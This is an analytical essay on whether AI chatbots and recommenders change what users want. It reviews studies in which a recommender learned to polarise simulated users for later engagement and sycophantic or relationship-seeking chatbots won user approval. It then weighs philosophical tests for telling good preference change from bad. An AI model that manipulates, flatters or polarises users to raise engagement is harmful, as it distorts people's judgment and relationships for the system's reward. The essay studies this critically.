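Before Carroll and colleagues analysed the incentive to influence users, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh looked for such influence in a 2021 simulation. They let a recommender of political content learn by trial and error what kept simulated users engaged. It learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because its later ones then engaged them more reliably. This shows that ordinary optimisation can produce the strategy without anyone suggesting it. But the strategy worked because the researchers had programmed the simulated users to become polarised, and real people may respond less predictably.

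The recent trials provide more limited evidence, but from real people. After the first conversation in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. Developers usually train on ratings of single conversations, which would favour the relationship-seeking versions, and these also leave people wanting more AI companionship. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Training on later ratings would therefore favour the relationship-seeking versions less strongly, but might still favour them.

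People also choose flattery when they can compare it with alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This fits the finding that users rated potentially disempowering conversations with Claude above average.

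These results show that training for approval can favour behaviour that changes people as a side effect. They don't show that training rewards the change itself, which would require people to give the system higher scores after they change. Likewise, the café owner gains from a customer's habit only if regular customers spend more than new ones.

Kirk and colleagues' data suggest that whether a system would gain from changing what people want depends on what the developer rewards. People found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging with every session, so a system trained on users' ratings would lose from this change. But they also grew sadder about the conversations ending than people with the relationship-avoiding versions did. For 23% of all participants, this sadness grew over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. If people who want a chatbot more also return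 to it more often, a system trained on return visits would gain. The trial didn't train a model on ratings or return visits, so it can't show how strong the incentive would be in practice.

### Whether deployed systems pursue such changes

A system could regularly change what people want without pursuing that change. To pursue it, the system would have to choose some of its actions because of what users will want afterwards. One sign would be that it accepts a lower score now for a higher one later, as when the system in Carroll and colleagues' example shows Bob conspiracy theories that he initially hates. The trials with real people can't test for this, because the researchers decided beforehand how each chatbot would behave.

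The closest evidence in these studies comes from Kirk and colleagues' tests of 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025. Another AI model scored their answers for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10, and the scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. The typical 2025 model behaved roughly like the trial's chatbot when set to 0.3, where 1 was the most relationship-seeking. Attachment in the trial peaked at about 0.5, so models in public use were already moving towards the range where people became most attached.

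This trend doesn't show why the models behave as they do. Training on short-term ratings might have produced it, since people like warmth at first, or companies might have decided that assistants should sound friendlier. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o is better documented. OpenAI partly blamed a thumbs-up signal, but that signal rewarded users' approval of each answer. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model flattered people in order to change what they would approve of later.

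A platform could test whether a system aims to change people's tastes by running two versions that differ only in whether later engagement counts towards their reward. If the version rewarded for later engagement shifted tastes more, and gave up some early engagement to do so, that would be good evidence that it was pursuing the change. Until someone runs such a test on a system the public uses, this claim has much weaker support than the claim that using a chatbot can change what people want. A city that cares whether its assistant draws the widower away from other people should measure that effect anyway, because it matters to him even if the software wasn't aiming at it.

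### Why the results don't settle whether people are better off

The preference changes Shi and colleagues found could be a form of learning. After talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support about 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Even people who had wanted a human came to rate AI support as highly as those who had wanted an AI had rated it at the start. People who talked to a human found strangers 1.2 points less judgmental than expected, although those who had asked for a human also received less support than they had hoped for. If experience corrected people's false expectations, a theorist who counts informed preferences has reason to prefer their later choices.

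The ratings would look much the same if the AI had distorted people's judgment. Participants reported how supported they felt, and an assistant that validates everything can make people feel supported without helping them. Their feelings also depended on more than what the AI wrote. People who had chosen the AI found it more empathetic than people who had not, though another model's ratings showed no difference in the empathy of its messages.

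People may also have learned something true and then applied it too widely. The AI wrote about 57 words per message, while the human listeners, who were strangers taking part in a paid study, wrote only 15. Someone could correctly learn that an AI is better company than such a stranger for five minutes, then wrongly infer that it would be better than her sister over a difficult year. She also couldn't learn from either conversation what confiding in an AI every evening might do to her friendships.

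Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence of such harm. After three weeks, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with others as before and didn't feel less understood by them, but they now felt that the AI understood them nearly as well as the people in their lives did. This could mean that flattery had made ordinary company less satisfying, or that they had noticed their friends don't listen very well. Their general mood was no different from that of people who had used the other chatbots.

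Kirk and colleagues also measured well-being directly, assessing people's emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and social health (loneliness and social connection) at the end of the month. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the chatbot differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, and neither difference was significant. These estimates are fairly precise, but they don't show how either version compares with having no chatbot.

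Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report other results from the 28-day trial with OpenAI. After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less. However, the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, and someone who is becoming lonelier may use a chatbot more.

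*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because users interact less with other people. A year is long enough for friendships to weaken, but users weren't randomly assigned to keep or give up their companion, so other changes in their lives may explain part of the pattern.

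Larger and longer trials could settle many of these causal questions. Suppose the city ran one and found that a winter of evening conversations with its assistant left widowers no happier or sadder, but made them prefer the assistant to the lunch club. A hedonist would see neither harm nor benefit so far. A preference-satisfaction theorist might see a benefit, because the assistant is available every evening and the lunch club meets once a week. An objective-list theorist who values friendship would worry about widowers no longer going to the lunch club, even if none of them missed it.

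## Whether good and bad preference change can be told apart without a theory of well-being

Suppose widowers came to prefer the city's assistant to the lunch club. Officials who didn't want to say whether friendship is good for people could ask how the preference arose, or whether the widowers endorse it. These procedural tests judge a preference by its history or endorsement, not by what is preferred. If they can separate good changes from bad ones, the city can guard against harmful preference shaping without a theory of well-being.

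In one hypothetical case, a tutoring program leads a woman who found mathematics dull to love it. In another, an app leads a man who never cared for games to love a compulsive one, in which he lines up coloured gems for prizes. Each now spends two hours an evening on the new passion, has given up the guitar for it and feels restless without it. Neither gets any practical use out of it. A year later, both say they are glad they changed.

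Most people would say the tutor did the pupil good, and many would doubt that the app did the player good. A procedural test can explain this difference only if the tutor passes and the app fails without anyone assuming that mathematics is the better thing to love.

### Honesty and reasoning

One test for bad preference change forbids AI systems from changing people's preferences by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. This rules out any game that deceives players about the odds of winning a prize.

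An honest app can pass, though. Suppose the game publishes its odds, explains that prizes come at unpredictable intervals because this keeps people playing, and shows the player how long he has been playing. He understands all this and carries on.

The tutor also doesn't argue the pupil into loving mathematics. It sets problems she can just about manage, praises her when she solves them and relies on practice for the rest. Many tastes develop like this. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, as well as Aristotle's view that moral education shapes desire through habit. If the test forbids every influence except argument, the tutor fails. If it allows praise and practice, its defenders have to explain why unpredictable prizes are different. Many games reward real progress and people still get hooked on them, so it isn't enough to say that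 praise tracks the pupil's real progress.

A system can also change what a person accepts as a good reason. If the app gradually persuades the player that being absorbed is reason enough to do anything, he can justify spending his evenings playing with sound reasoning from a premise he got from the app.

### Preferences about preferences

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have preferences about their own preferences. An addict may want a drug and also want to be rid of that desire. Similarly, if the player deleted the app every Sunday and reinstalled it every Monday, the desire to play would fail a test of higher-order endorsement, and applying that test doesn't require judging the value of lining up gems. When people call a game compulsive, much of what they mean is that players want to play it but wish they didn't.

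But Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is happy to have his craving. The player is like him, so the app passes the test. The tutor might fail it. Suppose the pupil grew up believing that mathematics was for men and is ashamed of enjoying it. She would rather not love it, but few people would conclude that the tutor had harmed her.

The app can also shape the player's higher-order preferences. It can award him badges for loyalty and introduce him to other devoted players until he thinks of himself as a gamer and is proud of it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when long interaction turns a system's objectives into its users' preferences. Asking the player whether he approves of his pride doesn't help much, since the app may have shaped that approval too.

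### Approval afterwards and beforehand

People's later judgements are some evidence of whether a change was good. A pupil who complains about her lessons in September may be grateful for them in June, and regret is a good sign that something went wrong. But the pupil and the player both approve of what happened to them, so approval alone can't distinguish their cases, and like Bob, they judge the change with preferences that the system helped to form. A system may also influence people without affecting their opinions of it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that an AI adviser changed people's decisions with no detectable change in how they evaluated it.

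A more careful tester could ask the pupil and the player again after three months without the program or the app. If the player then said he was glad to be free of the game, the tester would have a reason to distrust his earlier enthusiasm. But the pupil's interest might also fade in that time. The tester would then have to decide whether people judge a passion better after it has faded than while they feel it.

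The philosopher Krister Bykvist discussed a man who would want to be single if he married and would want to be married if he stayed single. Whatever he does, he will disapprove of it later. The pupil and the player, by contrast, approve of how they changed, but if they hadn't changed, both would probably have gone on playing the guitar and been glad of that instead. Their approval therefore doesn't show that either change was an improvement.

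Asking people beforehand avoids this problem, because the system hasn't yet influenced the person giving permission. It also respects people who don't want to change. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a survey in which 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

However, the player may have downloaded the game because he faced a lonely winter and hoped to get hooked on something. The pupil may have enrolled only because her employer wanted a certificate, and told the tutor not to bother making her like the subject. Then the app passes and the tutor fails. People also can't easily give informed permission for a love they have never felt.

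A system can also obtain permission in stages for a change that the person would refuse all at once. Suppose the player's interest in the game is measured from 0 to 10, and he will agree to an increase of one point at a time but no more. At 1, he would refuse a change to 6, but if the app asks him every week for one more point, he will agree five times and reach 6. Designers could prevent this by requiring his permission for the whole change at the start, but that would let his earliest self veto anything he might learn to care about.

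Pettigrew takes a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose the pupil's earlier self scores an evening of mathematics at −2 and her later self scores it at 8. With equal weights, the average is 3. If the player's earlier and later selves give the game the same scores, his average is also 3. To favour the pupil, someone would have to give her later self more weight than the player's later self, and the obvious reason for doing so is that mathematics is a better thing to love than the game.

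### Limits on how far a system may change someone

A city could also limit how much or how fast a system changes people. Sudden conversions are often a bad sign, and a slow change gives people time to have second thoughts or talk to their friends. Kanwal and Tran give a formula for this limit, which is one of five they set on a system and call "meta-preferences".

At each step t, they compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have under some baseline. If the distance between the two is Δ(t), the system must satisfy

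Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

B is a budget for influence over the whole period. δ caps the distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on speed. Suppose the pupil's interest in mathematics would have stayed at 1 without the tutor. With the tutor, it rises by one point a week for five weeks, then stays at 6 for the rest of the year. The weekly distances from the baseline add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + (47 × 5) = 250. If her interest had jumped to 6 in the first week, they would have added up to 52 × 5 = 260. The totals are close and the distance peaks at 5 in both cases, so the formula hardly distinguishes slow change from sudden change. A speed limit would compare each week's preferences with those of the week before.

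The budget also penalises lasting changes more than passing ones. A craze that raised her interest by five points for ten weeks would use up only 50. If the player's interest in gems followed the same path as the pupil's interest in mathematics, the budget would treat the two changes alike, whatever the values of B and δ.

The choice of baseline can separate the mathematics program from the gem game app. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention is a suitable baseline in some contexts, but that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor. If a tutor would also have brought the pupil to 6, the program's influence counts as zero. The app's influence still counts in full, because the comparison is with a man who never downloaded it. But an enthusiastic friend could have got him hooked too. Designers who compare the program with a teacher, but don't compare the app with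 such a friend, have already decided that teaching mathematics is acceptable. They might defend this by appealing to custom, since societies have mathematics teachers but no public teachers of gem games, but then whatever a society already does to its members would count as no influence.

The other four meta-preferences are no better at separating the two cases:

- **Inner coherence** is the limit on conflict between layers of preference. Kanwal and Tran would prefer practical goals to change to fit deeper commitments, but the conflict falls just as much if the commitments give way. The app could end the player's inner conflict by persuading him that he never cared about the guitar. The tutor might create conflict, if the pupil had meant to take over her father's shop and now wants to study.
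- **Reflective endorsement** is the limit on rejection in hindsight. It doesn't help here, because the pupil and the player both approve.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids a system to increase the expected error in factual beliefs that affect preferences. The player has no false beliefs about the game. Read strictly, the rule would catch a tutor that tells beginners negative numbers have no square roots, and plans to correct this later.
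- **Empowerment** tells a system to protect people's ability to shape their own future when it is unsure what they want. In ordinary life this favours mathematics, which opens up more careers than lining up gems. It doesn't help with a pupil who never uses what she learns, and designers still have to decide which options matter.

Kanwal and Tran say they are most concerned about large or rapid changes that leave a person "worse off". Their formula doesn't measure whether a change does this. The player is worse off by his old preferences and better off by his new ones, so judging whether he is worse off overall requires a standard independent of both. Kanwal and Tran can take that standard from their own outline of true well-being. Designers who wanted to avoid a theory of well-being could drop the phrase and defend the limits as a precaution that applies to good and bad changes alike. They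 could then say that the limits reduce the risk of serious harm, but not that any particular change was harmful.

Kanwal and Tran also accept that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, because a system may have to intervene to preserve people's agency.

Requiring systems to pass every procedural test at once doesn't solve the problem. An honest game that a willing player gradually comes to like more can pass them all. A tutor with a reluctant pupil fails at least one, because the pupil didn't approve of the change beforehand.

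### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers have had a similar argument about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options or bad conditions. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, the fox loses nothing by going without. Elster finds it hard to justify keeping the grapes from the fox on those grounds, since the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. A recommender could produce the same effect. If the assistant never shows a resident any choirs, she may stop wanting to join one, and her clicks will then seem to confirm that it was right to leave them out.

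Elster faults a preference for how it formed. An unconscious process makes the fox stop wanting the grapes he can't reach, whereas a Stoic deliberately trains himself to want less. But unconscious adaptation is often harmless. Many children want to fly like birds and gradually stop wanting to, and nobody thinks something has gone wrong.

Amartya Sen was more concerned that adaptation can hide deprivation. People who have been deprived for a long time may come to want only what seems possible, so a government that measures satisfaction will underestimate how badly off they are. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which nearly half of the widowers, but hardly any of the widows, said they were ill or in indifferent health, although he thought the widows were more deprived.

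Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that anyone who defends universal norms has to treat some objects of desire as more central than others for political purposes. On this view, whether an adaptive preference is a problem depends on what the person has stopped wanting. A woman who no longer wants equal pay may have lost something important, unlike one who no longer wants to fly. Rosa Terlazzo objects that Nussbaum's account includes only one of the two kinds of respect owed to people.

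Flourishing is also central to Khader's (2011) *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. Khader defines adaptive preferences as those that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that don't support it, and that they might give up after examining them and experiencing better conditions. Such preferences need not be irrational or unconscious. She proposes that public institutions start from a vague, minimal idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people they want to help.

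Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and an engineer reading click logs could make all of them. The first is to treat a choice as a considered preference when the person is making the best of bad options. The second is to overlook a forced trade-off. In her example, a woman risks contracting HIV from her husband because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refuses him. It would be absurd to infer that she doesn't care about her health. The third is to mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation.

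Khader rejects the view that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, partly because that view could lead institutions to encourage people to abandon their own value systems. In a review of Khader's book, the philosopher Ann Cudd replies that this argument infers what adaptive preferences are from what it is acceptable to recommend. Cudd seems right, since a preference could result from a lack of autonomy even if telling the person so would be offensive or useless. But her objection doesn't show that autonomy is the correct standard, and Khader's definition still explains why deprivation is a problem when the people affected are thinking clearly.

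Other philosophers look for a fault in the preference's history or endorsement. Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and separates good ones from bad ones by the person's appraisal of them. This faces the same difficulty as other tests of endorsement, since oppression can affect the appraisal as well as the preference. Eftekhari's *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some of these preferences involve an error in reasoning, because people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. For example, someone who misses a promotion might say she prefers a job with "responsibility" and start using that word for whatever her present job involves. An observer could detect this error without knowing which job was better for her.

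Eftekhari is answering Dale Dorsey, who argues that if something is wrong with the preferences in the standard examples, it can't be that they are adaptive. The cases of the pupil and the player give his view some support, because both adapted to what a program offered them, and knowing this doesn't help anyone decide which change was good.

Khader's minimal idea of flourishing doesn't separate the two cases either. If the player eats, works and sees his friends at weekends, his evenings with the game are compatible with basic flourishing. Nussbaum's political list may not separate them, since it is meant to cover what people need for a decent life, not how they should spend a free evening. We would need a much richer theory, which ranks understanding above idle play, to conclude that the pupil's new love is better for her than the player's is for him, and the devout neighbour and the man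 at the pub would dispute that sort of theory.

A city can criticise some adaptive preferences without a theory of well-being. *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* distinguishes preferences that are unreliable evidence of well-being from those that are unreliable evidence of what justice requires. Suppose a resident who uses a wheelchair has stopped wanting to swim because the pool has never had a hoist. The city can install a hoist because he is entitled to equal access, without claiming that he reasons badly or that swimming would be good for him.

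### Preferences that already exist

Another approach is to stop counting new preferences as gains. Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would remove his attachments to his spouse, his friends and philosophy, and leave him wanting only things that are easy to get, such as television. If well-being is the total satisfaction of desire, taking the pill could be best for him. Rawls objected that such theories treat people as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for greater overall satisfaction.

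On preference-affecting views, satisfying preferences that people already have is good, but creating new preferences and satisfying them isn't good in itself. These views resemble the position in population ethics that it is good to make existing people happier but neutral to create new people who are happy. Suppose the player wanted to play the guitar with strength 3 and now wants to play the game with strength 8. If we add up satisfied desires, he has gained 5. On a preference-affecting view, he has lost 3, because the new desire can't compensate for the old one. Likewise, Bob's new enthusiasm for conspiracy theories can't justify giving it to him.

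This explains well why people object to having their preferences engineered. But the pupil gave up the guitar, so she has also lost 3. On this view, the tutor may help her get a grade she already wanted, but her love of mathematics can't count as a benefit. On some versions, newly created desires also count as bad when they go unsatisfied. That would count equally against an app that leaves the player craving it all day at work and a tutor that leaves the pupil longing to do mathematics.

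In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018), Dorsey reaches a related conclusion about prudence, or what people have reason to do for their own good. He discusses Faith, who wants to become an astronaut but could take a pill that makes her prefer what she can have without the effort. A preference theory seems to imply that either choice would serve her equally well. Dorsey answers that value lies in the thing she prefers, not in the combination of having a preference and satisfying it. Her reasons come from the preferences she will have if she doesn't alter them, and those favour space travel. On his view, it is imprudent for her not to become an astronaut, but taking the pill is neither prudent nor imprudent.

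Dorsey admits that there may sometimes be no fact about what a person's future preferences will be, and says that the person's prudential obligations are then indeterminate. Such cases may be rare with preference-changing pills, but they could be common among people who talk to an assistant every day, since the assistant influences their preferences in every version of their future.

These views also rely on a theory of well-being if a city uses them to decide what benefits people. They imply that satisfying an existing preference is good for someone but that gaining a new preference that is then satisfied isn't, which a hedonist would deny. A city could instead adopt the same rule as a principle of respect, and treat people's present commitments as limits on what it may do to them.

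### Autonomy instead of well-being

That suggests a better defence of neutrality. The city could ask whether the system respected someone's right to run her own life, rather than whether the change was good for her. Stealing a smoker's cigarettes may improve his health, and he may even be grateful years later, but it is still theft. Manipulation could be wrong in the same way, regardless of how it affects the victim's well-being or what he later thinks of it.

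A rule based on autonomy might require a system to be honest about its goals, let people refuse or leave easily, and preserve their ability to reconsider. The city can defend these requirements without saying what makes a life go well. They would rule out much of what worries people about real apps, such as false odds, hidden targets and accounts that are hard to close. People's later approval wouldn't excuse a violation, so a system couldn't get around the rule by shaping that approval.

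A theory of autonomy still has to say which influences undermine it. On one view, these are the influences that work only while a person is unaware of them. But the player still finds the honest game hard to stop playing after he has read how it works, as many gamblers do with slot machines. The tutor may depend on a little concealment, because the pupil's success might encourage her less if she knew that it had chosen easy problems to build her confidence. This view therefore counts the tutor, but not the game, as undermining autonomy.

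A defender can accept that an honest game, freely chosen and easy to leave, wrongs nobody. People's unease about the player may come from their experience of less honest games, or it may just be snobbery about gems. A hedonist who believes that the player enjoys his evenings as much as the pupil does would agree that there is nothing to explain. But if the city accepts this answer, it can't say that the tutor did more good than the app, only that both treated their users properly.

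Some defenders might try to avoid that problem by arguing that mathematics strengthens the pupil's ability to reason, and so makes her more autonomous. They are then treating autonomy as something to increase, not only as a limit on how systems may treat people. If they think it is worth increasing because an autonomous life is better for the person who lives it, they have adopted part of a theory of well-being, one that a neighbour who prizes obedience to God would reject. If they think citizens need autonomy to take part in public life, their reason is political, but it more clearly supports lessons in reading contracts and weighing evidence than instilling a love of number theory.

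### Teaching, therapy and care

An assistant that recommends evenings out can try to leave people's tastes roughly as they are, but a teacher can't, because changing what pupils know and care about is part of the job. Kanwal and Tran note that many institutions deliberately shape preferences, and that democracies expect schools to develop values such as fairness and tolerance. A rule against manipulation forbids a tutor from lying to its pupils or shaming them, but it would allow a course in lining up gems if the course was taught honestly.

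A school can justify teaching arithmetic by its usefulness in almost any life, much as Rawls justified a fair share of income. This explains why pupils should be able to do fractions, but not why a teacher should want them to enjoy poetry, or be pleased when one of them falls in love with mathematics and never uses it. If parents and voters chose the curriculum, the designers of an AI tutor wouldn't have to rely on a view of the good. But the voters would have to consider what is worth a child's time, and young children can't give informed approval beforehand.

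Therapists can usually work from their clients' own goals. Charlie's chatbot could help him question his unhealthy thought patterns if he had asked for that, or if they were stopping him from doing things he valued. This approach is harder to use when an illness affects the goal itself. A patient with anorexia may want above all to weigh less, and may endorse that wish on reflection. Doctors can say that starvation has impaired her capacity to decide, and bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those produced by coercion or illness. Doctors can also say that she will die, which people with very different theories of well-being accept as a reason to act. Neither reason settles how far a therapist should go once she is out of danger, such as whether to help her tolerate meals or look forward to them. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to ask her, and by then she may be well enough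 to answer.

Autonomy is less helpful as a guide for people who can no longer reflect on their preferences. Suppose a woman who always despised television quizzes told her family that she never wanted to spend her days in front of them. She now has severe dementia and laughs at them every afternoon. A care assistant must either turn off something she enjoys or override the only considered judgment she ever made on the matter. It can be honest either way, so its designers can't use a rule against manipulation to decide whether it should leave the television on.
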